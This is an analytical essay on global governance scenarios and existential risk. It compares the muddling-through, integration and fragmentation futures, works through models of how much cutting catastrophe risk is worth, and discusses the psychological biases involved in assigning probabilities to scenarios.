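Muddling through can last only until a crisis exceeds what improvised cooperation can handle. How fast a crisis unfolds matters as much as how large it is. The financial crisis of 2008 was enormous, but it left governments time to meet. Patrick (2014), in *The Unruled World*, describes how they turned the G20, until then a forum for finance ministers, into a crisis committee of national leaders. At their London summit in April 2009, seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers failed, the leaders backed some $5 trillion of stimulus. A long-range nuclear missile, by contrast, reaches its target in about half an hour, so leaders would have to rely on whatever channels and habits they already had.

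Governments also have to fix the weaknesses that a near miss exposes. When the United States disabled the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, some other members set up an interim appeals process that follows WTO rules. This fix is partial because it covers only the members that join, but it gave them a working way to appeal.

Finally, the great powers have to keep talking, and their leaders have to receive accurate reports of what the other side says. Kahler doubts that the reports are accurate. In China, Russia and the United States, small circles of loyalists increasingly run foreign policy, and because they owe their positions to the leader, they have strong reasons to tell him what he wants to hear. Hotlines are of limited use when advisers have misinformed leaders about their rivals. Kahler still considers a war between major powers unlikely, and thinks they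 could cooperate on dangers they all want to avoid, such as nuclear war and AI accidents, because this requires simpler institutions than a trade system does.

The Strategist's *US disruption might revitalise the global rules-based order* adds that muddling through requires enough important states to still gain from the present order and the United States to sustain at least parts of it.

### The "rising" world and the "G2" world

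In the GLOBE project's "rising" world of 2035, governments muddle through with a lot of help from business. Saz-Carranza and colleagues call this world's governance "incremental". States put economic growth first, and large companies and megacities gain power. WTO members agree on minimal reforms that temporarily end the paralysis of the Appellate Body. The Security Council starts working again because the superpowers are on good terms, though its membership and veto are unchanged. The United States and China together revive the UN climate talks.

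Private bodies write and enforce many of the rules, and international organisations contract out much of their work to companies. This avoids deadlock among governments, but the GLOBE team expects regulatory failures, poor coordination and weak accountability. Very large firms promote their own rules, which compete with more neutral ones, and technology companies gain an outsized role in security. Income inequality widens within many countries, and terrorist groups grow as discontent spreads.

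Private regulation may work well enough for most products, because a firm that sells something unsafe loses customers or pays damages. An existential catastrophe would leave no customers and no courts, so a firm cannot bear the full cost of causing one and has too little reason to guard against it. Global public goods are benefits, such as disease surveillance, that everyone enjoys whether or not they pay. The GLOBE team says that providing them remains a significant challenge in this world. Most protection against extinction is a global public good.

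The Blavatnik School of Government's "G2" scenario for 2040 describes managed competition between the United States and China. Their leaders meet every year. The two countries have signed an AI safety agreement and a pact limiting economic coercion, and they share some technology, though not the most advanced. China has gained votes at the IMF, while Europe has lost some. The G20 has agreed ten years of funding for clean energy and climate adaptation in poorer countries.

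The team's imagined shocks show how such a partnership would choose its priorities. After hacks traced to China destroy most of a cryptocurrency's value, Washington accuses Beijing, but the two agree a rescue package and decide which countries may receive IMF help. The EU and India are left out of talks on new rules and try to derail them. When unrest closes the Panama Canal, the American government considers sending troops, then settles on joint private ventures with China to keep it open. A heatwave in Europe and Africa gets much less attention. Both powers contribute to a small relief package, insist that northern Europe should pay most, and treat the resulting migration as other countries' responsibility.

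This suggests that a "G2" world would cope best with dangers that frighten both governments, which probably include nuclear war and loss of control over AI. It would be fragile because so much would depend on those two governments. Kahler quotes the China specialist Ryan Hass, who thinks the recent softening in American policy is an effort to "buy time and build insulation", not a change of direction. If both sides are using a truce to prepare for the next contest, their agreements may not survive that contest.

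"Rising" and "G2" are hopeful versions of muddling through, because relations between the superpowers are good or at least stable. In Kahler's bleaker "stagnation", established institutions survive, but governments no longer use them to negotiate or innovate, and the deadlock over trade spreads to climate and health. An analyst who used "rising" alone to represent muddling through would make it look safer than it is.

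### The case for "good enough" governance

Patrick, a scholar of international institutions, took the phrase "good enough" from Merilee Grindle of Harvard, who had urged aid donors to stop handing poor countries long lists of reforms and look for the minimum that would allow progress. Patrick applies the same advice to world politics, where governments need more cooperation than formal institutions supply and agreements among 193 states come slowly if at all. He favors breaking a problem into manageable pieces and taking each piece to whichever group can act on it, such as a regional body, a coalition of willing states or a partnership with industry.

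One of Patrick's examples is the naval effort against piracy in the Indian Ocean, which included ships from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia. These governments all wanted safe sea lanes, though they agreed on little else.

Events since 2014 give the argument mixed support, and suggest that improvised arrangements are easy to break but also fairly easy to rebuild. Patrick described the G-8 as surprisingly resilient, but within months its other members suspended Russia for seizing Crimea. Patrick also presented the Trans-Pacific Partnership as a step towards freer world trade. The United States abandoned it, but the remaining members adopted their own version, which Kahler cites as proof that middle powers can sustain an agreement without the two largest economies.

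Patrick has since written more warily. Patrick (2021), in *The New "New Multilateralism"*, credits small coalitions with speed, flexibility and room to experiment, but asks in the subtitle "at what cost?" Patrick (2025), in *League of Nations Redux?*, considers what will follow now that the United States has given up leading multilateral cooperation. The original essay relied on Washington to start many of the coalitions. The economist Danny Quah argues that smaller states can rebuild the order themselves, since they lose most from disorder, and that the result need only be "multilateral-enough". That may work for trade, but smaller states cannot limit other countries' nuclear arsenals, and Kahler accepts that the major powers remain indispensable there.

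Critics object to the low standard of "good enough" governance. In *1945's Lesson*, Plesch and Weiss (2015) argue that it will not be adequate unless governments also revive the United Nations.

How well governance has to work depends on the danger. Stopping most attacks is enough for a fleet fighting piracy, but a system that catches most attempts to build an extinction-level pathogen could still fail disastrously. Patrick's own list of fields in which technology has advanced faster than the rules includes cyberwar, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and geoengineering, several of which are among the things existential-risk researchers worry about most.

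### What the present patchwork covers

The most detailed survey of these gaps is Rhodes and Kemp's *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2024, first published in 2019). It maps the treaties, organisations and expert networks that deal with each major hazard. Its threshold is the loss of at least a tenth of the world's population, so some of the disasters it covers would not be existential.

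| Hazard | What exists | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Many treaties on prevention; inspectors; test monitoring | Arsenals still large enough for nuclear winter; little planning for the aftermath |
| Pandemics and biological weapons | Disease surveillance; health regulations; a weapons ban | No inspections under the ban; weak national capacity to contain outbreaks |
| Climate change | UN convention; Paris Agreement; scientific panel | No mechanism for tipping points or extreme warming |
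| Solar geoengineering | Non-binding moratorium | Almost no binding rules on research or use |
| Asteroids | Good detection, warning and planning for deflection | Little preparation for an impact |
| Volcanic super-eruptions | Networks of scientists and observatories | No responsible organisation; no standard alert levels |
| Advanced AI | Voluntary principles; safety work by companies and researchers | No international law aimed directly at the most capable systems |

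Some rows have changed since 2019. WHO members have completed a pandemic treaty, though the United States has left the organisation. Governments have founded WAICO, and the United States and China have agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The main gap in the AI row remains, because the channel does not limit what anyone may build.

Risks do not receive governance in proportion to their danger. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that super-eruptions occur about once every 17,000 years and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts once every several hundred thousand years. On these estimates, eruptions are more than ten times as frequent, yet they receive less international attention. The chemical weapons ban was supported by an organisation of about 500 people, while the biological weapons ban was supported by three people.

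In *A system under stress*, the conclusion to the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 risk report, Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape make a similar comparison. Space agencies begin a coordinated response when the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth passes 1 per cent. They consider a collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards far more likely, but no comparable mechanism exists for it.

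Almost every row also shows weak preparation for the aftermath. The bodies concerned with nuclear war, asteroids and eruptions concentrate on preventing or predicting the event, and leave what follows to general disaster agencies. Rhodes and Kemp found that the UN's disaster office and its main framework deal with natural disasters of ordinary size. All three catastrophes could darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world, so the foundation's food reserves would fill a gap in preparation for all of them. No central body exists to identify this shared gap or pay to fill it.

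### Whether a crisis must end it

People who think muddling through cannot last argue that improvised cooperation will eventually meet a crisis too big or too fast for it. *Global Governance 2025* took this view, and the table above shows several places where such a crisis could occur. *The Other Path to 2100* (2022), a chapter in *Planet in Peril*, predicts that in a century of continued rivalry, the tools for managing the gravest dangers would stay very weak and large joint projects would be rare.

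The opposing argument is that crises keep improving the system. Joyner points out that the institutions founded after 1945 survived because they were flexible. The veto let the Security Council fail to resolve one dispute without breaking up, and the IMF took on new work after the fixed exchange rates it was created to manage collapsed in the early 1970s. The 2008 financial crisis led to stricter capital rules for banks and a new Financial Stability Board. Mineur and colleagues describe some institutions adapting from within while new networks test alternatives alongside them.

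The G20's history gives both sides some support. Its members promised during the crisis not to repeat the trade wars of the 1930s, and when the United States raised tariffs sharply in 2025, most other countries signed new trade agreements instead of doing the same. But the G20's momentum faded once the panic passed, European governments resisted giving up votes and board seats in the financial institutions, and by 2025 the United States was boycotting the summit.

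Health offers a closer parallel to existential risk. In 2006 and 2007 the international system for sharing influenza samples broke down. The WHO repaired it by making samples traceable and creating a framework for stockpiling vaccines and treatments for poorer countries. But in the 2009 influenza pandemic, and again in 2020, governments put their own populations ahead of an effective global response. Negotiators also failed to add inspections to the biological weapons ban in the early 2000s, and by 2019 they had not resumed the effort.

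Those who expect muddling through to break down would have to show that the yearly chance of an overwhelming crisis has a minimum, above zero, that piecemeal reform cannot lower. Such a crisis would then be close to certain given enough time, whereas it may never come if reform keeps lowering the chance fast enough. A minimum is most plausible for hazards that governments get no practice in handling, such as super-eruptions, and for technologies that change faster than governments can make rules.

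Anyone who argues that muddling through can last would have to show that the reforms that follow crises outlast the fear that produced them, protect against the next danger as well as the last one, and reduce risk faster than new technology adds to it. Researchers could test part of this by listing past near misses, identifying the fault that each exposed, and checking whether anyone had fixed it within ten years.

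Eighty years without a civilisation-ending crisis may seem to show that muddling through can last, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because if such a crisis had occurred, there might be nobody left to study the record. The history of smaller crises is more informative, but it mostly shows governments improving where failures are frequent and survivable, as in finance and seasonal disease. Kahler is fairly hopeful about piecemeal cooperation but still thinks it unwise to rely on a crisis to produce a new order.

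### A stage as well as an end state

Muddling through can be the most likely future for the next decade and still be unlikely to last a century. Suppose a world that is muddling through has an 80 per cent chance of still doing so ten years later, and otherwise moves permanently into integration or fragmentation. The chance that it is still muddling through is then about 33 per cent after fifty years and 11 per cent after a century. These figures are invented, but they show how someone could sensibly treat muddling through as the default in a ten-year plan and as a passing stage in a hundred-year one. *After the rupture*, from the European foreign-policy think tank ECFR, already describes the present as an interregnum, a gap between two orders.

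A natural pandemic or a financial panic, for which nobody is obviously to blame, could push such a world towards integration. Shocks with a culprit push it towards fragmentation, for example a naval clash in the South China Sea, an outbreak that one power blames on another's laboratory, or a cyberattack on the systems that control nuclear weapons. Experts and leaders surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranked two shocks of this second kind as the top immediate risks, with economic confrontation between states first and armed conflict between states second.

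How well the powers were getting on before a shock may matter more than the shock itself, as in the Blavatnik team's two Panama crises. The same cryptocurrency hack leads to a joint rescue in the "G2" world and to a new round of trade restrictions in "G vs G". Two past financial collapses suggest the same, since governments responded to the one in 2008 with a joint stimulus and to the one in the 1930s with competing tariffs.

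Muddling through can also end slowly. Kahler describes today's partial agreements as islands of cooperation that might gradually join into archipelagos, quietly leading to integration. Without leadership from the EU or a group of middle powers, the agreements might stay separate or develop conflicting rules. Meanwhile, major powers could withhold money and attention from the older institutions until little remained to reform.

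A three-way choice leaves out these movements, and especially their order. Between 1914 and 1945 the world went through war, a weak attempt at integration, rival blocs, a worse war, and then the founding of the United Nations. Officials in Washington and London worked on the design of the UN during the war and had proposals ready when it ended. If they had treated the fragmentation of the 1930s as a final state, they would have seen no point in planning new institutions.

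What the foundation's money can achieve in a bad period depends on whether fragmentation is permanent. If it is, funds for treaty institutions are mostly wasted. If integration follows, the same funds could keep inspectors trained and draft agreements up to date until governments want them again. Food reserves and safety research would improve the chance of reaching that point.

The order also affects how much danger the world faces along the way. Two futures might both end in strong common institutions by 2100. In one, governments build them before engineered pathogens and very capable AI become widespread. In the other, rival blocs spend the middle decades of the century racing to develop both and, if they survive, cooperate only afterwards.

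## Attaching risk to each scenario

To compare how dangerous the scenarios are, the foundation has to give each one a risk per century, meaning the probability of an existential catastrophe in a given century if none has happened before.

An analyst can build a scenario's total existential risk from separate hazards. Suppose, for illustration, that a fragmented world faces a 10 per cent risk per century from AI, 8 per cent from engineered pathogens and 3 per cent from everything else. If the hazards are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.97, or about 80 per cent, so the total risk is about 20 per cent. The analyst can split each hazard further. The risk from war, for example, is the chance of a great-power war multiplied by the chance that such a war would end in extinction or permanent collapse.

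If the risk is *r* in every century, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Small differences in *r* become enormous over time:

| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | Chance of surviving 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 1 in 5 billion |
| 1 in 6 | 16% | 1 in 83 million |
| 10% | 35% | 1 in 38,000 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% |

The one-in-six row uses the best-known estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Jebari and Adler point out that if this risk stayed constant, the chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years would be 84 per cent. Ord does not expect it to stay constant. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, an interview about the book, he describes the period since the invention of nuclear weapons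 as "a time of greatly heightened risk".

It would be a mistake to copy Ord's one-in-six estimate into a single scenario, because it is an average over better and worse futures. It already assumes that humanity will take significant steps to protect itself, and he thinks the risk would be about twice as high if it did not. The estimate is also rough. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) later judged that the risk from climate change was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had risen.

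### Why constant risk limits the value of reducing it

Bostrom estimated that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save a hundred million lives in expectation. He assumed that if humanity avoided extinction now, it would go on to live on a habitable Earth for another billion years. *High Risk, Low Reward* (Thorstad, 2023) examines the case where later centuries are dangerous too.

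Let *v* be the value of one century of human life. Assume that every century is worth the same, that the risk of catastrophe in each century is *r*, and that nothing of value follows a catastrophe. If humanity survives this century, it gains *v* for this century, an expected (1 − *r*)*v* for the next, (1 − *r*)²*v* for the one after, and so on. The series adds up to *v*/*r*. Surviving this century is therefore worth five centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent, and a hundred if it is 1 per cent.

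Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and doesn't change the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*, so the project is worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving the risk is worth half the value of a century whether it falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent, because halving a higher risk raises the chance of survival more, but the future it protects is expected to be shorter. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only the value of one century.

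The result is worse, when measured in percentage points, for anyone who thinks the risk is high. A one-point cut is worth 0.01*v*/*r*, which is the value of one century if the risk is 1 per cent and a twentieth of that if it is 20 per cent. With Bostrom's population of a billion and a constant risk of 20 per cent, his tiny cut would save an expected 50 lives instead of a hundred million. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, similarly concludes that people who take extinction risk into account have a reason to consume before disaster strikes, and so less reason to pay to prevent it.

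Thorstad tests several ways around the result, including the possibility that a project's effects last, as a treaty body's might. If the risk per century is the same before and after, removing all danger for *N* centuries adds only the value of *N* centuries. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, from 20 to 18 per cent, would add five-ninths of the value of a century.

Another way is to let the value of a century grow over time, perhaps because populations grow and people live better. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 of today's centuries when the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 49,950 when it is 0.2 per cent. Growth therefore makes risk reduction seem astronomically valuable mainly to people who already believe the risk is low.

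A better reply starts from uncertainty about *r*. *Extinction risk and longtermism* considers two estimates of a constant yearly risk, 0.1 per cent and 0.01 per cent. Surviving this century is worth about 10.5 centuries under the first estimate and 100.5 under the second. If the two are equally credible, the expected value is about 55 centuries. Averaging the two yearly risks first would give only about 19. The right procedure, which also applies to scenarios, is to calculate the value under each estimate and then average the values, because most of the expected future lies in the case where the risk is low.

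### The time of perils

The "time of perils" hypothesis replaces constant risk with a temporary danger. Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to a final level *s*. A safe world is worth *V* = *v*(1 − *s*)/*s* to those who reach it. Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*V*.

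The part before the plus sign covers the dangerous centuries and can never exceed *v*. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth. With a 20 per cent risk during the dangerous period, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk has these values, in centuries:

| Final risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
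| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Under constant risk, the same cut is worth 0.1 centuries. Under the hypothesis, it is worth 160 times as much if the danger lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.1 per cent, but hardly any more if the danger lasts twenty centuries and risk then falls to 1 per cent. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Protection is worth a great deal to the first, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

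So the hypothesis requires a short period of danger followed by lasting safety, and Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting one. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies would spend more on safety and less on extra consumption, which could eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the gravest dangers come more from new technology than from consumption, and that governments may not spend the amount that is optimal in the model. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and eruptions, but Ord puts all natural risk this century at only one in ten thousand. Thorstad does not examine the possibility that advanced AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of one agent able to manage the risk.

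These arguments matter for governance scenarios because wealth or technology could bring safety without integration. If Aschenbrenner were right, the risk might also fall in a world that muddled through, and integration would matter much less. An analyst who lets the risk fall only under integration is assuming that wealth and technology would not be enough without it.

The danger could also return. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* generalises Thorstad's model so that risk can follow any path, including several dangerous periods, or "great filters", separated by calmer ones. In the constant-value case, adding another dangerous period lowers the value of a five-year risk cut by only about 18 per cent, because a long calm period still follows. A return to permanent danger would lower that value far more.

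Muñoz Morán also calculates with annual risk, which suits the projects that foundations fund. A risk of 20 per cent per century equals 0.2229 per cent per year. If that risk lasts a hundred years and then drops to 0.01 per cent per year, halving it for five years is worth about 28.6 years of life at today's level. Halving the danger of a technology for five years would be a remarkable achievement, but a project could at least attempt it. Muñoz Morán suspects that few reductions in risk last more than fifty years, because politics and technology overtake them or because somebody else would have made the same improvement later.

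### Three scenarios with invented numbers

In this illustrative example, existential risk is 20 per cent in every century under fragmentation and 10 per cent under muddling through. Under integration, it is 15 per cent in this century and the next, because uniting the world could itself provoke conflict, and 0.1 per cent in every century after that.

Surviving this century is then worth 1/0.20, or 5 centuries, under fragmentation and 10 under muddling through. Under integration, surviving this century secures it and gives an 85 per cent chance of surviving the next. Surviving the next century secures that one and the safe centuries that follow, worth 1/0.001, or 1,000 centuries, in total. The value of surviving this century under integration is therefore 1 + 0.85 × 1,000, or 851 centuries.

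| Scenario | Value of surviving this century | Value of a one-point cut in this century's risk | Weight | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | 5 | 0.05 | 35% | 0.018 |
| Muddling through | 10 | 0.10 | 60% | 0.060 |
| Integration | 851 | 8.51 | 5% | 0.426 |

The total is about 0.50 centuries. Integration accounts for 85 per cent of it, despite being by far the least likely scenario, because nearly every future in the example that lasts ten thousand years is an integrated one. An analyst who averaged the three risks for this century (13.75 per cent) and held that figure constant would value the same cut at only 0.07 centuries.

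If integration's weight falls to 1 per cent and the other two weights rise in proportion, the total drops to about 0.17. Nobody can reliably tell a 1 per cent chance of world integration from a 5 per cent chance, yet the difference cuts the value of the project by two-thirds. Other changes have the following effects, each made on its own:

| Change to the example | Value of a one-point cut under integration | Weighted total |
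|---|---|---|
| None | 8.51 | 0.50 |
| Fragmentation's risk is 30%, not 20% | 8.51 | 0.50 |
| Integration's dangerous period lasts five centuries, not two | 5.25 | 0.34 |
| Integration's final risk is 1%, not 0.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Integration's final risk is 0.01%, not 0.1% | 85.01 | 4.33 |
| Once safe, integration has a 1% chance per century of breaking down into a world with 10% risk | 0.86 | 0.12 |

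Increasing the estimated danger of fragmentation by half barely changes the total risk. This is awkward, because the danger of rival blocs is the estimate that historians, military analysts and AI researchers could improve most. The total depends far more on the weight given to integration, its final level of risk and its permanence, for which there is almost no evidence.

The final risk is especially hard to defend. A risk of 0.1 per cent per century implies that a safe world would last about 100,000 years on average, about twenty times as long as written history. Jebari and Adler say that how much integration would reduce the risk is "difficult to predict". They claim only that the centuries, and perhaps millennia, after the dangerous period are likely to be survivable. A final risk of 1 per cent per century would be consistent with that claim, since it leaves a 74 per cent chance of surviving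 three thousand years, but it would reduce the project's value by about three-quarters.

The final risk also has to include permanent tyranny. Caplan guesses that if the number of countries falls to one, the chance of world totalitarianism within a thousand years is 25 per cent. This works out at 2.8 per cent per century, 28 times the final risk in the example. Not all such regimes would be permanent, but if even one in ten were, they would add more to the final risk than everything else combined.

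How long integration lasts matters as much as the final risk. In the last row of the table, the risk in each safe century is unchanged, but integration has a one in a hundred chance of ending in any century. This lowers the value of the cut almost exactly as much as raising the final risk to 1 per cent, because a long future depends on the institutions lasting as well as working.

A world may also move from a bad scenario to a better one. Suppose a world that is muddling through has a 1 per cent chance, at the end of each century, of moving into permanent safety at 0.1 per cent risk. A one-point cut in risk in that scenario is then worth about 1.01 centuries instead of 0.10, and muddling through contributes more to the total than integration does. The large gap between the scenarios in the original example comes partly from the assumption that a world never leaves the scenario it starts in.

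So far the example has valued only a cut in this century's risk, but a project might instead make integration more likely. On the original numbers, today's world is worth about 723 centuries if it is heading for integration and 9 if it is muddling through, so moving one percentage point of probability from muddling through to integration would be worth about 7 centuries. That is about fourteen times as much as the one-point risk cut, which seems to favour the foundation's treaty institutions. But the figure depends even more on the final risk and on permanence, and a project that promotes integration might promote a version that is neither safe nor lasting.

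### Turning ten narratives into numbers

Two papers share the title *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*. In the earlier one, Haqq-Misra and colleagues built ten scenarios. In the later one, Blanco and colleagues (2026) turned those scenarios into a simulation of collapse and recovery.

The simulation advances one year at a time for a thousand years. Each civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses up a fixed amount every year, while its technology grows. It collapses if the stock runs out or if a random hazard strikes, and the chance of a hazard is the same every year. A collapse destroys part of its technology and starts a dormant period of up to about a century. The civilisation then gets back a fraction of its original resources and begins again. Blanco and colleagues ran each scenario 200 times, varying most of the inputs slightly but keeping the hazard rate fixed.

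As with the hazard rates, they chose the other inputs by reasoning from the stories. For instance, they assume that a society ruled by one person keeps 50 to 70 per cent of its technology through a collapse and recovers in 40 to 60 years, because central command can organise the rebuilding. A society ruled by a few keeps 20 to 60 per cent and takes 50 to 100 years. They acknowledge that these values are "not based on empirical observation".

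The outputs follow closely from these choices:

| Scenario | Years until the first stock runs out | Assumed hazard per year | Equivalent per century | Result over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching (surveillance state) | 333 | 0.3% | 26% | Nearly 10 collapses |
| Sword of Damocles (fragile high technology) | 1,600 | 0.5% | 39% | About 4.5 collapses |
| Living with the Land (subsistence) | 240 | 0 | 0 | About 6.6 collapses |
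| Transhumanism | 25,000 | 0.05% | 5% | No collapse in about two-thirds of runs |
| Deus Ex Machina (expansion led by AI) | 692 | 0 | 0 | First collapse around year 689 |
| Golden Age (abundance, shared power) | Never | 0 | 0 | No collapses |

The Golden Age never collapses because it uses up nothing and faces no hazard. Deus Ex Machina collapses around year 689 because its 900 units of resources last 692 years at 1.3 units a year. In cases like these, the results follow directly from the assumptions. The simulation is more informative when hazards, depletion and recovery interact, as in the Ouroboros scenario, a world of repeated booms and collapses. A society in that scenario that recovers 15 per cent of its resources after each collapse goes through three collapses in a thousand years, compared with only one for a society that recovers 60 per cent.

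Some inputs fit their scenarios poorly. Living with the Land describes people who use simple tools and discourage technology, yet it has the highest depletion rate of all ten scenarios, more than twice that of a surveillance state with settlements in space. According to the paper, the growth rates come directly from the earlier study, but only one of the ten, for the fiercely competitive Wild West scenario, matches the published table. The mismatch does not change when civilisations collapse, because growth has no effect on resources in the model, but it makes the link between the scenarios and their numbers harder to trust.

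Seven of the ten scenarios collapsed in every run. Haqq-Misra and colleagues made no claim about how likely any scenario was and warned against reading probabilities into how often a feature appears in the set, so this result does not mean that civilisation has a 70 per cent chance of collapse.

Blanco and colleagues found that the depletion rate and the share of resources recovered usually affected the results most, and they suggest that using fewer resources may matter at least as much as reducing existential hazards. That conclusion depends on how they built the test. They varied the depletion rate 25-fold. Every collapse in their model also ends in recovery, even one caused by an "existential" hazard, so the model will understate the value of preventing permanent loss.

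The simulation's structure is more useful than its numbers. It separates the chance of a collapse from the quality of the recovery, so it can account for projects that aid recovery, such as food reserves or the Svalbard seed vault, which holds more than a million samples and might help survivors farm again. But the hazard rates cannot be used as *r* without an estimate of the chance that a collapse is permanent. If one hazard-driven collapse in ten were permanent, the surveillance state's 26 per cent would become a risk of roughly 2.6 per cent per century; if half were, it would be about 13 per cent. Under the earlier formula, the value of a one-point cut in risk differs fivefold between these two cases, and the simulation provides no evidence about which is closer to the truth.

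## Whether scenarios should be given probabilities

In the invented example of three scenarios, the value of a project fell by two-thirds when the weight on integration dropped from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The easiest way for an analyst to choose such weights is to treat the most believable scenario as the most probable. Psychologists have studied this habit for decades, and it produces predictable errors.

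### Reading a story as a forecast

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less probable. Suppose a scenario of integration needs ten things to happen, each with an 80 per cent chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. In a well-built scenario, earlier steps make later ones more likely. If the first step has an 80 per cent chance, and each of the others has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario rises to about 50 per cent. A scenario can never be more likely than its least likely step.

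People often break this rule. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested it on 115 people attending a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent in the first group and 0.47 per cent in the second, although the second event cannot happen without the first.

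Students at the University of British Columbia did the same with natural disasters. They put the chance of a North American flood that drowned more than a thousand people at 2.2 per cent, and the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1 per cent.

The error seems to come from the causal link between the parts of the story. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58 per cent thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, only 29 per cent made the equivalent mistake. Scenario writers work hard to supply causal links, so a good scenario is especially likely to produce the error.

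One objection is that the forecasters in Istanbul may have learned something from the longer question. A person who had not thought of Poland would reasonably raise their estimate when reminded of it. This might excuse the forecasters, but it is still a problem for anyone using scenarios to estimate probabilities. If people think of causes only when a story mentions them, they will overrate the futures somebody has written about.

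According to Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a different objection, that many such biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking for percentages is not enough, since 65 per cent of 147 students still gave a higher figure for men over 55 with heart attacks than for all men with heart attacks. But analysts can borrow the idea by asking people to imagine 1,000 centuries that begin like this one. They can then ask in how many the great powers accept binding courts, and in how many of those they do so because of a nuclear accident. The second number obviously cannot be larger than the first.

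Stories also bias readers towards outcomes that come about in one way over outcomes that could come about in many. The success of a careful plan makes a good story because each step leads to the next. Its failure is harder to tell as a story because any of many unlikely mishaps could cause it. If twenty independent mishaps each had a 3 per cent chance of wrecking a plan for integration, the plan would fail 46 per cent of the time, even though no single story of failure would look likely.

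### Equal weights and missing futures

An analyst who distrusts these impressions might give every scenario the same weight. This isn't neutral, because the result depends on how the analyst divides up the future, even when nothing about the world has changed. If the scenarios are integration, fragmentation and muddling through, integration gets a third. If the analyst splits fragmentation into separate blocs and warring blocs, which is sensible for other reasons, integration gets a quarter. If the analyst instead splits integration into a dense union, a union to restrain weapons, a world state and an imposed singleton, integration gets two-thirds in total.

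How an analyst divides the future also affects the weights people choose by judgement. *Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments* (Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai, 2005) reviews two relevant findings. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed that people tend to judge an event more likely when they see it broken into its parts, an effect known as unpacking. Baruch Fischhoff and others showed that people underestimate the probability of catch-all categories such as "all other causes". A scenario set unpacks a few futures in detail and puts the rest in a catch-all or omits them.

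Omissions matter because weights that add up to 100 per cent give every missing future a probability of zero. Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025), in *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, found such a gap in a widely used set from the consultancy Oxford Economics. The set has no scenario that combines low economic growth with low warming, or high growth with high warming, though both are possible. They could find the gap because the scenarios, though detailed, reduced to two or three underlying variables, few enough for anyone to check which combinations are missing. The same check works on governance scenarios built from great-power relations and institutional strength.

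### Experiments with scenario exercises

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political experts' predictions, tested whether working through scenarios improved their judgement. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) sorts experts into "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes generally forecast better. Scenario consultants claim that imagining more futures cures overconfidence, so one might have expected the exercises to make hedgehogs more like foxes.

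*Mind Wide Open*, a 2006 blog post about the book, describes an exercise in which Tetlock had experts imagine how Canada might break up and how Japan's economy might develop. Beforehand, the probabilities the experts gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent. Each story of a break-up had made that outcome seem more likely, and the experts had not lowered their estimates for the other outcomes to compensate.

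According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect was greater for specialists than for people from other fields, for foxes than for hedgehogs, and for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same. Adding detail made the effect worse. When Tetlock pointed out that the probabilities did not add up to one, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had reached during the exercise.

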